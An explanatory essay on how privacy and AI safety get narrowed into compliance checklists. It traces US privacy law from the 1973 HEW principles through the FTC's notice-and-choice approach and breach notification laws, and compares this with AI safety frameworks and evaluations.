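# How privacy and AI safety get reduced to compliance checklists

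## What does it mean for a broad safety concept to become a checklist?

Most people want privacy and safety, but these ideas are so broad that few could say exactly what conduct either one rules out. Before a regulator, a court or a company's compliance staff can act on either idea, someone has to turn it into requirements that another person can check, such as a notice on a website, a test result or a signed record. The resulting list may give people roughly the protection they wanted, or it may leave most of it out. US privacy law since the 1970s is the best-documented example, and some critics now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is going the same way.

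### Rules, proxies and audits in a kitchen

Food hygiene law aims to stop people falling ill from what they eat. Lawmakers can pursue that aim with substantive rules, which govern what a business may do or what result it must reach, such as a ban on serving contaminated food. They can also use procedural rules, which govern the steps a business must take, whatever the result, such as writing a cleaning schedule or keeping a temperature log. British law has both. According to Babergh District Council's *Food hygiene, inspections and rescoring*, all but the lowest-risk food businesses must follow a documented system that identifies what could go wrong and sets controls to prevent it, usually with some records to show that the controls have worked.

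A food inspector cannot watch every meal being prepared, so they rely on proxies, which are easy to check and stand in for things that are hard to check. Examples include the fridge temperature, the state of the worktops and the log book. British inspectors score a kitchen on its food handling, the condition of the premises and "confidence in management", which covers records and training, according to East Devon District Council's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*. The business then gets a rating from 5 down to 0, which reflects the standards found at the time of the inspection, according to the Food Standards Agency's *How food hygiene ratings work*. An audit is this general kind of examination, in which someone compares conduct or records with a set of criteria and reports whether they match. Much depends on the criteria, because an auditor who checks only that the log is complete doesn't learn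 whether the cook looked at the thermometer before filling it in.

Rules can also apply at different stages of a firm's work. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules about planning, action and outputs. Output rules are substantive, planning rules are procedural, and action rules can be either. For example, "do not reuse cooking oil" limits conduct, while "log every delivery" only adds a step.

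One of their cases is American meat and poultry. Inspectors had long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required processors to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm charts its production line, lists the hazards at each stage, identifies the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point. It also records how often it will check the limits and what it will do when a reading falls outside them. The firm chooses its own limits and methods under the regulations. Government inspectors do not have to approve the plan in advance, but they can review it and all the records, and take their own samples. A firm that ships contaminated food breaks the regulation even if its paperwork is in order.

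### Fair information principles, safety frameworks and safety evaluations

The fair information practice principles (FIPPs) are a family of rules for handling personal data that limit use and require accuracy, access and security. They began in 1973 with a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The committee proposed five principles in HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*:

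- No record-keeping system may be secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Any organisation that holds personal data must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

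The committee wanted Congress to write these into law, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations. Later bodies issued several further lists.

In an AI safety framework, an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) traces Anthropic's safety levels to the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

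A safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI model is dangerous or behaves badly. For instance, evaluators might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Safety frameworks depend on such tests because developers have no other systematic way to learn that a model has crossed a threshold. The score is again a proxy, in this case for how the model will behave when a great many people use it, which nobody can observe before release.

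### The claim that AI is following privacy

*AI Ethics is being narrowed on purpose - Just like privacy was*, an August 2025 Substack post, argues that privacy used to concern what a company does with a person's data, but came to concern whether outsiders can get at that data. It argues that AI ethics is being redefined in a similar way.

Suppose a weather app collects its users' locations and sells them to a data broker, under terms the users accepted without reading. The sale is clearly a privacy problem if privacy is about what companies do with data, but not if privacy is only about keeping intruders out, because the broker bought the data. A company could spend heavily on security, pass every security audit, and still sell its users' locations.

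The 1973 principles give the claim some initial support. The rule against reusing information for a new purpose and the duty to keep data reliable both restrain the record keeper itself. Protection against intruders is only implied, as part of the duty to take precautions against misuse. Reducing privacy to security would therefore keep only part of one of the five principles. Historical evidence is needed to show whether American law narrowed privacy that far.

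The post's title asserts intent, but a concept can narrow without anyone intending it, for example if many officials and managers each settle for what they can check. The post is also about AI ethics, a looser label than AI safety that includes fairness and the social effects of ordinary AI products. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other, since a company could neglect fairness while testing diligently for catastrophic misuse, or the reverse.

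### What "narrowing" can mean

The word covers at least three different changes, and a law or policy can undergo one of them without the others.

A safety concept can narrow to cover fewer harms. If food inspectors stopped looking for undeclared allergens and tested only for bacteria, they would be narrowing food safety, even if their bacterial tests were excellent. The Substack post alleges that privacy was redefined in this way, so that it still covers exposure to outsiders but no longer covers misuse by the company.

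A safety concept can also become a checklist when compliance is judged by steps taken instead of results. The law may still cover the same harms, but a business satisfies it by adopting a policy, appointing an officer and training staff, and nobody checks whether the harms became rarer. Scholars call such measures symbolic compliance when they signal obedience to a law without necessarily achieving its aim.

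Easy measures can also replace hard ones. For example, the EU's AI Act identifies general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Schuett and colleagues point out that computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. They accept it as a first filter, after which developers above the threshold must assess risks in detail, and the outcome decides whether further duties apply. The threshold would narrow the law only if regulators used it in place of that assessment.

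The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that one of these changes can happen without the others. The limits on diesel exhaust covered the right harm and applied to the pollution itself, not to paperwork. Only the measure failed. Regulators tested the cars in a laboratory, and Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and cut emissions while it ran, so the cars passed and then polluted more on the road.

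### Why precision is a different matter

Turning a broad principle into a specific rule can have benefits as well as drawbacks, which Schuett and colleagues illustrate with driving. A 70-mile-an-hour limit is more specific than a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed", and it fits some situations badly, since 70 is far too fast in thick fog. But drivers know in advance what the limit forbids, and a camera can catch those who break it. Under the broader duty, each driver first has to judge what speed is reasonable, and enforcement means arguing over individual cases.

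The principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. It applies to systems that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, but a developer can endorse it without changing anything. If the regulator lacks the staff or information to dispute the developer's interpretation, the principle doesn't constrain anyone. In that case, even a modest rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities before release would add protection.

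Specific rules have their own risks, which Schuett and colleagues also list: they go out of date, cover too much or too little, and encourage box-ticking and searching for loopholes. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), a paper on what happens to automated compliance systems when a new government inherits them, draws a similar lesson from older legal scholarship. Precise rules limit officials' discretion, but they also help people who can predict how officials will judge compliance, and who may then satisfy a standardised procedure without honouring its purpose.

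Regulation does not always move from the general to the specific. Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation begin mostly with principles, under close oversight, and become more rule-based as safety practices mature. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. From the 1990s, the regulator relaxed its detailed requirements in favour of broader ones, partly because the detailed ones had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. In privacy, the 1973 HEW committee never meant its principles to stay vague, and proposed to give them legal effect as "safeguard requirements" that a court could enforce.

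A precise rule should be judged by comparing the protection people had before it with the protection they have after it. The rule narrows a concept when it replaces a broader duty that had some force, or blocks one that lawmakers were about to adopt. If the older duty was unenforceable, the same rule may be the first real protection anyone has had.

### Four signs of narrowing

Four signs can help to separate narrowing from ordinary precision:

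1. Substantive duties disappear. Limits on conduct and required results drop out of the law or policy, or survive only as statements of purpose. A prohibition that still stops firms from doing something profitable counts as evidence against.
2. Documents replace results. A firm complies by producing a plan, a notice or an assessment, and its legal position stays the same whether the harm rises or falls.
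3. The regulated party writes the criteria. The firm, or an industry body acting for it, decides what to measure and what counts as a pass.
4. Regulators accept the documents as proof. They read the file and do not test the product, take samples or investigate for themselves.

The American meat plant is a mixed case. Processors set their own limits, and reading plans and records is a large part of the oversight. But the law still prohibits shipping contaminated food, and inspectors may take samples, so good records alone don't prove that a plant complies. A regime can therefore involve a lot of paperwork, much of it designed by the firms themselves, and still hold them responsible for the result.

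Criteria written by the firm are alone only weak evidence of narrowing, because there can be good reasons for them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries in which firms differ and outputs are hard to monitor, since managers know the most about their own hazards. Schuett and colleagues similarly assume that AI developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. But they also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Their proposal therefore depends on close outside scrutiny, without which a company would both write its criteria and judge whether it met them.

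The disappearance of substantive duties is the most direct of these signs, but it is harder to apply to AI than to privacy because it requires an earlier standard for comparison. Privacy has a written one in the principles of 1973, though they were only recommendations. Frontier AI developers had few binding safety duties specific to them before the 2020s, so a short list of legal requirements today does not prove that anything has shrunk. Evidence of narrowing would have to come from elsewhere, such as a promise that a company later weakened, or a proposed duty that lawmakers replaced with a filing requirement.

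## How did privacy's principles shrink to notice and choice?

The HEW committee backed its five principles with draft "safeguard requirements" for Congress to enact, which were stricter than the principles. The principle on new uses required only "a way" for people to prevent a use they had not agreed to, and a company could argue that an opt-out form provides one. Under the draft requirement, however, an organisation could use data only for the system's stated purposes, as the person reasonably understood them, unless it had explicitly obtained that person's informed consent. The committee also wanted organisations to keep records accurate enough for fair decisions about people, remove out-of-date data from their computers, and log every use. The draft covered businesses as well as government.

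### The Privacy Act and the 1977 commission

Congress adopted most of the principles' content the following year, but applied it to far fewer organisations. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers only information that federal agencies collect and store, as Susser points out in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019). Most private organisations, such as banks and shops, had no duties under it.

The Act also created the Privacy Protection Study Commission, and Congress asked it how far the same requirements should apply outside the federal executive. The commission reported in 1977 and then closed, according to the *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974, 2004 Edition* (2004). The law professor Fred Cate describes its three aims in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006):

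- Organisations should intrude less. They should tell people in advance what they collect, and should not collect a few types of information at all, such as arrest records in employment.
- Records should not cause unfair decisions, so organisations should keep them accurate, complete and relevant, and people should be able to see and correct them.
- People should have a legally enforceable expectation of confidentiality, which would restrict a record keeper's freedom to disclose their data.

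Cate considers this perhaps the broadest set of principles anyone proposed in the United States, although most recommendations applied only to certain situations or types of record. The commission also emphasised individual choice. It wanted people to know what an organisation would collect so that each could decide "whether the trade-off is worthwhile for him", and where interests conflicted it preferred to let individuals strike their own balance. So the idea that notice equips people to protect themselves existed about twenty years before websites began to post privacy policies.

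Congress never passed a general privacy law for business. Instead, it passed separate laws for particular sectors, including one for video rental records and another for cable television records, as Solove and Hartzog recount in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, a 2014 law review article. No federal law directly protected the data that ordinary merchants collected.

### The OECD's eight principles

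The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a longer list in September 1980. It addressed the list to member governments as a recommendation, covering both the public and the private sector. The eight principles in the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) are:

1. Collection limitation: there should be limits on what organisations collect, and they should collect it lawfully and fairly, with the person's knowledge or consent where appropriate.
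2. Data quality: data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.
3. Purpose specification: an organisation should state its purposes no later than the moment of collection, and should keep later uses to those purposes or compatible ones.
4. Use limitation: any other use or disclosure needs the person's consent or the authority of law.
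5. Security safeguards: organisations should take reasonable measures against loss, unauthorised access and similar risks.
6. Openness: people should be able to find out what kinds of personal data exist, what they are for and who controls them.
7. Individual participation: people should be able to obtain data about themselves, challenge them, and have errors corrected or erased.
8. Accountability: whoever controls the data should answer for following the other principles.

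Some privacy principles bind an organisation whatever its customers want. Cate notes that data quality and security seem non-negotiable, while consent can override the limits on use, and openness and participation are meant to inform and involve people. When the OECD revised its guidelines, it kept the principles on collection, data quality and purpose (OECD, 2013). The international list did not shrink, so the reduction to notice and choice in the United States must have an American explanation.

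### The FTC's five principles, and then four

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. In the mid-1990s it began to study what websites did with their visitors' data, and in June 1998 it reported to Congress. The report's staff authors, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998), in *Privacy Online*, reviewed the American, Canadian and European codes since 1973 and named five principles that they considered "common to all of these documents":

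1. Notice: tell consumers about data practices before collecting anything. The report calls this the most fundamental principle.
2. Choice: give consumers options about secondary uses, meaning uses beyond those needed to complete the transaction.
3. Access: let people see the data about them and contest errors.
4. Integrity and security: keep data accurate and secure.
5. Enforcement: provide some mechanism, public or private, to make companies comply and to compensate people they harm.

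The HEW and OECD lists also both limited new uses of data, so a search for common ground doesn't explain why the FTC's list omits those limits. The FTC replaced them with choice. HEW's draft rule barred a company from using data for a new purpose without the customer's explicit consent. The FTC's principle let the company offer either an opt-in, which allowed the new use only if the customer agreed, or an opt-out, which allowed it unless the customer objected. The FTC also dropped limits on collection altogether.

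In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress to turn its principles into law for commercial websites. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) listed four: notice, choice, access and security. The number had varied from the start, although commentators often describe the 2000 list as a further cut. An FTC press release about the 1998 report already listed four principles. Robert Pitofsky, the agency's chairman, also listed four when he proposed legislation to Congress in July 1998 in *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web*, but the FTC (1999) went back to five. The 2000 list left out enforcement, but the FTC still called it a critical ingredient of any privacy programme, and the law it proposed would have given an agency the power to enforce the other four.

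| Principle | Type of rule | HEW, 1973 | OECD, 1980 | FTC, 1998 | FTC, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on collection | Substantive | Not a separate principle | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on new uses | Substantive | Yes, unless the person consents | Yes, with exceptions for compatible uses, consent and law | Replaced by choice | Replaced by choice |
| Accuracy | Substantive | Yes | Yes | Yes, under "integrity" | In the proposed law, only a right to correct errors |
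| Security | Substantive | Yes, as precautions against misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openness | Procedural | Yes | Yes | Reduced to notice | Reduced to notice |
| Access and correction | Procedural | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement or accountability | Procedural | In the proposed code, not the five principles | Yes | Yes | In the proposed law, not the four principles |

The FTC's way of measuring progress narrowed the principles a little further. Its surveys examined what websites said about their practices, which is a proxy for what they did. In the 2000 survey, 88% of a random sample of busy sites posted at least one privacy disclosure, but only 20% of those collecting personal information addressed all four principles even in part. Because access and security were complicated to put into practice, the FTC also calculated the share of sites that met the standards for notice and choice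 alone, which was 41%.

### Why the FTC enforces the posted policy

Congress did not pass the law the FTC proposed, so the agency was left with its general power under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if a statement, omission or action is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. False advertising is the standard example. From the late 1990s the FTC applied the same reasoning to privacy policies. If a company said it would not share customers' addresses and then sold them, it had misled those customers, and the FTC could bring a case.

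The FTC has to prove that a company's conduct did not match its policy. A website that says it sells addresses to anyone who pays, and then does so, has not deceived a reader of the policy. Solove and Hartzog point out that if a website has no policy, it has made no promise to break, so the FTC would seem to have nothing to enforce unless some other statute covered the company. The FTC told Congress in 2000 that it generally had no authority to make firms adopt a privacy policy or follow the fair information principles. Some later statutes closed part of this gap. California, for example, requires commercial websites that collect its residents' personal information to post a policy.

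Customers tried to enforce privacy policies as contracts, with little success. After the attacks of September 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued them for breaking their privacy policies. The claims failed, mainly because the passengers could not show financial damage. One court also observed that they had not claimed to have read the policy. Solove and Hartzog find that contract law has played hardly any part in privacy since, so the FTC became the main enforcer almost by default.

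There were respectable reasons for regulating this way. Susser explains that companies often discover what data are worth only after collecting them, and that people differ in how much they care about privacy, so individual agreements can suit both sides. The approach also makes the regulator's job easier, because officials only have to check whether a firm kept to the terms it wrote, not decide which uses of data are acceptable. But each company then sets most of the standard by which the FTC will judge it, which is one of the signs of narrowing. The company's lawyers also have a reason to promise little and disclose a lot.

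### Annual notices from banks

Congress wrote much the same model into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a law on financial services. A financial institution could pass a customer's non-public information to an unaffiliated company if it had clearly described its disclosure practices and given the customer a chance to opt out. It also had to resend the notice every year, even if nothing had changed. By July 2001, institutions had mailed roughly two billion notices, at an estimated cost of $2 billion to $5 billion.

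Cate counts only three substantive restrictions on the use of personal information in the Act's privacy title. Institutions may not share account numbers with outsiders for marketing, or transfer data to outsiders for marketing once the customer has opted out. Nobody may use "pretext calling", which means obtaining a customer's information under a false identity. The Act separately called for security standards. Otherwise, a bank could comply by sending clear notices, however widely it shared customer data. Customers who disliked the transfers they couldn't opt out of could only look for another bank.

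Health data got stronger protection. Under federal rules of 2001, amended in 2002, hospitals and insurers need a patient's specific written authorisation for most uses other than treatment and payment, and they may not refuse treatment to a patient who won't sign. The rules have many exceptions, and Cate cites them as another example of reliance on notice and consent. But they treat a patient's silence as refusal and protect patients who refuse, which makes them much closer to HEW's draft than to the banking law.

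### A school app changes its policy

Suppose a school asks parents to install an app that manages pick-up times. Parents enter their names, car registrations and pick-up times, and the privacy policy promises that the company will use the data only to organise pick-ups. A year later, the company changes the policy to say it will use the data to build advertising profiles of the parents. Parents can opt out in the settings, but most never open them.

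The OECD principles require the company to have consent or legal authority for any use incompatible with the purpose it specified when it collected the data. Advertising has so little to do with getting children into cars that it is hard to call the new use compatible, and announcing the change doesn't make it so. No law authorises the profiles, so the company needs the parents' consent. The OECD guidelines don't define consent, so the company could argue that parents who did nothing have consented, but on an ordinary reading they have agreed to nothing. HEW's draft rule required explicit consent, so the parents' silence would not have been enough.

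The FTC's list leads to a different result. The new policy gives notice by describing the advertising, and the opt-out is an accepted form of choice for secondary uses such as advertising. If the company also lets parents see and correct their data and stores it securely, it satisfies all four principles and may profile every parent who didn't opt out.

FTC enforcement could still protect the parents who signed up in the first year, because the company collected their data under a narrower promise. Using that data for advertising breaks the promise, and the FTC could treat it as deceptive. Solove and Hartzog also list retroactive policy changes among the practices that the FTC has treated as unfair. But this protection depends on how the company worded its first policy. If the company had reserved the right to use the data for "marketing and other business purposes", using it for advertising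 would not have broken a promise.

A parent who joins after the change has less protection under either list. The policy now names advertising before the company collects anything, so the OECD's purpose specification principle is no longer an obstacle, and only the vaguer requirements of fair collection and relevant data remain. Purpose limits do much less to restrain a company that declares broad plans at the start than one that changes its plans later.

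The answer changes again if the children type in the data themselves. The 1998 report recommended a law requiring notice to parents and their consent, and that year Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers children under 13. Under the act, the company could not treat a parent's silence as permission.

### Cate's argument that the principles became procedural

Cate argues that the early lists mixed substantive duties with procedural ones, and that lawmakers and regulators in the 1990s and 2000s kept mainly the procedural ones. In his account, the purpose of the rules also shifted from protecting people against unfair or harmful uses of their data to giving each person control over it, so that notice, access and enforcement all served to help people choose. The FTC's principles let a company collect whatever it liked once it had given accurate notice, and the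 notice could contain almost any terms, however unfair.

Cate proposes that governments stop making so many ordinary uses of data depend on individual preferences. A credit report, for example, would be useless if borrowers could veto the unfavourable entries. Governments should instead adopt substantive restrictions that prevent specific harms, which Cate compares to other consumer protection standards that a company and its customer cannot bargain away.

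Cate goes too far in writing that the duty to keep data accurate is "completely missing" from the FTC's principles, and even quotes the passage of the 1998 report that contains it. Landesberg and colleagues write there that data must be accurate and secure, and that companies should take reasonable steps to ensure this, such as using reputable sources, checking data against other sources, and destroying or anonymising out-of-date data. This requirement applies whatever the customer has chosen, so at least one substantive duty besides security survived in 1998.

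Cate's description fits the law that the FTC proposed in 2000 much better. The proposal's security requirement covered only protection of the data, and it addressed accuracy only through the customer's right to correct mistakes. A company no longer had to check its records, so an error could stand until the customer found it. The FTC was inconsistent, though, because it still asked companies to keep data accurate in a summary of the principles earlier in the same report.

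Cate also classes every principle except security as procedural, whereas the FTC (1999) called notice, choice, access and security "substantive" principles. Notice is clearly procedural, because a company can give notice no matter what it does with the data. Choice is harder to classify, since the company must stop if a customer objects, but this protects only the customers who do object. Even with both corrections, Cate's main point holds. Neither version of the FTC's list limited what a company could collect, or stopped it from putting data to a new use when the customer did nothing.

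### Solove and Hartzog on the FTC's case law

Solove and Hartzog accept that the FTC began by policing broken promises, but argue that its enforcement had become much "thicker" by 2014. The FTC had acted against misleading statements outside privacy policies and against notices that failed to make an important practice clear. It had also used its power over unfair practices, which does not depend on a promise. That power covers substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that are not outweighed by benefits. Solove and Hartzog's examples include unfair default settings, improper uses of data, and the retroactive changes that would matter to the school app.

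Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, so courts rarely ruled on them. Yet privacy officers and their lawyers study the settlements to learn what the FTC expects. Solove and Hartzog conclude that the settlements work much like the common law, in which rules build up from one decision to the next. General standards became more specific, and some industry norms became minimum requirements. The settlements can also require a company to do more than keep its promises, such as delete data or undergo independent assessments.

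This is good evidence that American privacy law was broader than the FTC's four principles, but weaker evidence that the missing principles had returned. The FTC had brought just over 170 privacy complaints since 1997, about ten a year, and its privacy division had around 45 staff to cover most of the American economy. Solove and Hartzog themselves describe a full set of substantive rules, independent of what companies promise, as something the FTC could build on existing foundations. They also wrote about a later period than Cate did. The FTC brought nine privacy complaints in 2002 and 24 in 2012, so part of the case law they rely on did not exist when Cate wrote.

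### Purpose limitation in Europe

The European Union made limits on new uses of data legally binding. Its 1995 data protection directive required every member state to pass laws covering businesses as well as public bodies. One of its central principles was purpose limitation, under which an organisation must process data for a specific purpose and may later use them only in compatible ways. The directive also required independent authorities with power to investigate and punish violations, and gave individuals legal rights against organisations that broke the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, kept purpose limitation. A European regulator can therefore ask the school app's owner whether advertising is compatible with managing pick-ups, a question not covered by the FTC's list.

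Like Europe, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, a group of Pacific Rim economies, limited both the collection of personal data and new uses of it. But its framework, adopted in 2004, gave more attention to notice and choice than the OECD had.

Cate calls the directive's principles the "high-water mark" of substantive legal protection for privacy, but doubts that European practice matched them. Consent came first among the directive's grounds for processing data, and it could waive many of the substantive protections. One large American financial institution reported that it had no difficulty with European consent rules, because it printed the consent notice above the signature line on its account-opening form, so nobody could open an account without agreeing. Some national authorities tried to reduce the role of consent by arguing that people cannot give it freely in certain relationships,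 such as between employee and employer.

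## How did privacy come to mean preventing data breaches?

By 2000, security was the only substantive duty left among the FTC's four principles, and access soon lost most of its force. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group, described how this happened in its comments to the agency, *Refocusing the FTC's Role in Privacy Protection* (2009). An advisory board could not agree on how websites should let people see their data, and the FTC then took the position that it could not act on the matter. CDT called the result a "notice, choice and security regime". It credited this regime with some progress on corporate compliance, but thought the approach had reached the limits of its usefulness.

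### Why security was easy to keep

Limits on collecting and using data restrict the company itself and can reduce its revenue. Security rules mainly target outsiders, whom the company already has reasons to keep out. Companies might object to the cost of a particular security rule, but they had little reason to oppose such rules in principle.

Security is also easier to audit than privacy. *Breached!*, Solove and Hartzog's 2022 book on data security law, quotes the law professor Derek Bambauer's distinction between the two: privacy determines who should be able to see and change information, and security puts that decision into effect. An auditor of security can therefore take the company's list of authorised users as given and test whether anyone else can get in. To audit a limit on use, the auditor would have to ask whether those users should have the data at all. Solove and Hartzog warn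 that security also involves difficult trade-offs, but an engineer can at least inspect encryption and access controls.

The way companies divide up the work also favours security. Solove and Hartzog describe interviews in which another law professor, Ari Waldman, found that some companies treated privacy and security as the same thing and worked only on security. Others gave their IT department the money to fix security flaws and left the rest of privacy to a compliance department with a small budget. The companies then reported that they were protecting their customers' privacy.

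### California's law of 2002

California passed the first breach notification law, which requires organisations to tell people when outsiders have obtained their data. Joseph Simitian, one of its two sponsors, told its history in a talk printed in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). As a new member of the State Assembly, he had planned a modest bill requiring websites to post and follow a privacy policy. Less than 48 hours before the deadline, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. One of them, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a duty to notify people of breaches. Simitian had already passed over that idea as too ambitious, but the other lawyer thought it might at least serve as a bargaining chip. The bill passed the Assembly with 41 of 80 votes, the minimum needed.

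In April 2002, hackers got into a state database containing the Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state workers. The state discovered the intrusion a month later and took another two weeks to tell the workers, who included all 120 members of the legislature. Simitian and a senior senator, Steve Peace, then put the duty to notify people of breaches into two identical bills, AB 700 and SB 1386. Many Republicans were more comfortable with the bills because they covered state agencies as well as business. The Assembly unanimously gave AB 700 its final approval, and the governor signed both bills.

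Simitian wanted people to know they were at risk so they could protect themselves, and he hoped "shame and cost" would push organisations to improve their security. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, saw the law as part of a shift of responsibility from hackers to the organisations they hacked. The law placed a new burden on businesses and did not replace any broader duty. Simitian's original plan would have let companies write whatever privacy policy they liked.

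### What the law requires

The duty applies to state agencies and to anyone who does business in California and holds computerised personal information, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1166* (2010). In its original form, the law worked like this:

- The trigger is that an unauthorised person has acquired a resident's data, or that the organisation reasonably believes so. Legislators softened this part to protect companies in cases where someone had seen data without acquiring them, or had acquired them in good faith.
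- The data must combine a name with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number and the code needed to use it. California added medical information in 2008.
- The organisation must send the notice without unreasonable delay, but the law set no number of days, and the organisation could wait if the police needed time to investigate. Some states later set fixed deadlines.
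- If the stolen data were encrypted, the organisation generally does not have to tell anyone.

Under that definition, a thief could take a customer's whole shopping history or a record of their movements without triggering a notice, as long as none of the listed numbers were taken too. Other laws add a further test. A federal law for the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, requires notice only when there is a "reasonable risk" that someone will misuse the data.

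However, breach laws judge an organisation's security mainly by its results, as Regan (2009) points out in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*. A company can choose its own precautions, but if those precautions fail, it has to notify the people affected, no matter how good its security manual is.

### ChoicePoint and the spread to fifty states

ChoicePoint was a data broker with about 19 billion records. In February 2005 it disclosed that it had sold the Social Security numbers, addresses and other details of about 145,000 people to criminals posing as business owners. It had discovered the fraud more than four months earlier, according to Fox News' *ChoicePoint to Pay $15M in Customer Data Theft Settlement* (2006). California law required it to tell the Californians affected, and after the publicity it told people in other states too.

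The criminals got the data by becoming ChoicePoint's customers, without breaking into its computers. Solove and Hartzog call this a breach through the "front door". In their view, it raised the question of who should be allowed to buy the data, which is usually a privacy question. Yet they also identify the breach as the point after which American data security law split from privacy law and became its own field.

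The FTC settled with ChoicePoint in 2006 for $10 million in penalties and $5 million for victims. The company had to ensure that it supplied consumer reports only to legitimate businesses for lawful purposes, a real limit on disclosure that rested on a 1970 credit reporting law. It also had to run a security programme and have an independent professional audit it every other year until 2026. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said the message was that "consumers' private data must be protected from thieves". ChoicePoint could still compile and sell files on people who had never dealt with it. The settlement came to about 1.4% of the company's 2005 revenue, which rose 15% to a record $1.1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC/ChoicePoint Reach Privacy Deal; 2005 Results Noted* (2006).

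Other companies soon disclosed breaches too. By the end of October 2005, a privacy group had counted 80 breaches in eight months, involving the data of more than 50 million people. Regan reports that forty-four states had breach laws by June 2009, and *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) reports that all fifty had them by 2018. Members of Congress introduced almost twenty bills in 2005 and 2006 but passed no general law, partly because rival committees replaced the text of each other's bills.

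Regan's analysis helps explain why breach laws could cover every industry when American privacy laws had not. Industries had long argued that each needed data for different purposes and should have its own rules. Theft or loss is a problem whatever the company meant to do with the data, so legislators could require notice without deciding which uses were acceptable. The notices also gave journalists and politicians a running count of breaches. Companies did not have to announce new uses of their customers' data in the same way, which probably helped make breaches the most visible privacy problem.

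### From broken promises to unfair security

The FTC's early security cases, like its other privacy cases, relied on broken promises. In 2002, it accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, a sign-in service. It went further in June 2005 with a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores whose customers' card details had been used for fraudulent purchases. The FTC alleged that the company's failure to take reasonable precautions, such as encrypting card data, was an unfair practice in itself, without accusing BJ's of breaking any promise. The ChoicePoint complaint challenged both the company's security practices and its statements about them, according to *ChoicePoint*, a note to clients from the law firm Kelley Drye. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor security as unfair, in a case against the Wyndham hotel group.

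A company could no longer avoid security duties by making no promises about data, but it could still avoid most limits on how it used the data itself. One likely reason is that the FTC must show substantial injury to call a practice unfair, and a fraudulent card payment is easier to prove than the indignity of being watched. The law did not require the FTC to stop at security, though. CDT pointed out that the agency had already called tracking people's internet activity unfair in three spyware cases, and urged it to apply the same reasoning to ordinary businesses.

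### Sears tracks its own customers

A breach law leaves out cases like that of Sears, the American retailer. In 2007 and 2008, Sears invited some visitors to its websites to join an online community, and offered a $10 coupon to those who installed software and kept it for a month. The software recorded what they did online, including the subjects and recipients of their emails, their bank statements and their prescription records. Sears described the tracking starting around line 75 of a long agreement, which appeared in a small box ten lines at a time.

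None of this would trigger a breach notice, because no unauthorised person had acquired the data. The customers had installed the software and accepted the agreement, and their data went to the company that had offered the software.

The FTC acted against Sears for not disclosing the tracking clearly enough. The 2009 settlement required Sears to delete the data, and to give prominent notice and get express consent before any future tracking. CDT objected that another company could lawfully do the same thing with a slightly clearer notice. It wanted the FTC to apply data minimisation, which allows a company to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. CDT doubted that a retailer needed anyone's banking records.

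Facebook relied on the same boundary in 2018, when *The Guardian* reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested 50 million users' profiles through an app. Facebook insisted this was not a data breach, because users had chosen to share their data and nobody had broken into its systems. But the app had also collected data about users' friends. Facebook required apps to have a privacy policy but checked only that the link to it led to a working web page.

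Solove and Hartzog argue that companies prefer to call such events privacy problems because the law often punishes security failures more heavily. This case does not fit that explanation well, since the FTC fined Facebook a record $5 billion. But the agency could impose such a fine only because Facebook had broken an earlier settlement.

### What breach laws changed inside companies

Harriet Pearson, IBM's chief privacy officer, said in Computerworld's *IBM exec on breach notification, data security* that breach laws and the globalisation of business were forcing American companies to think harder about the risks of holding sensitive data.

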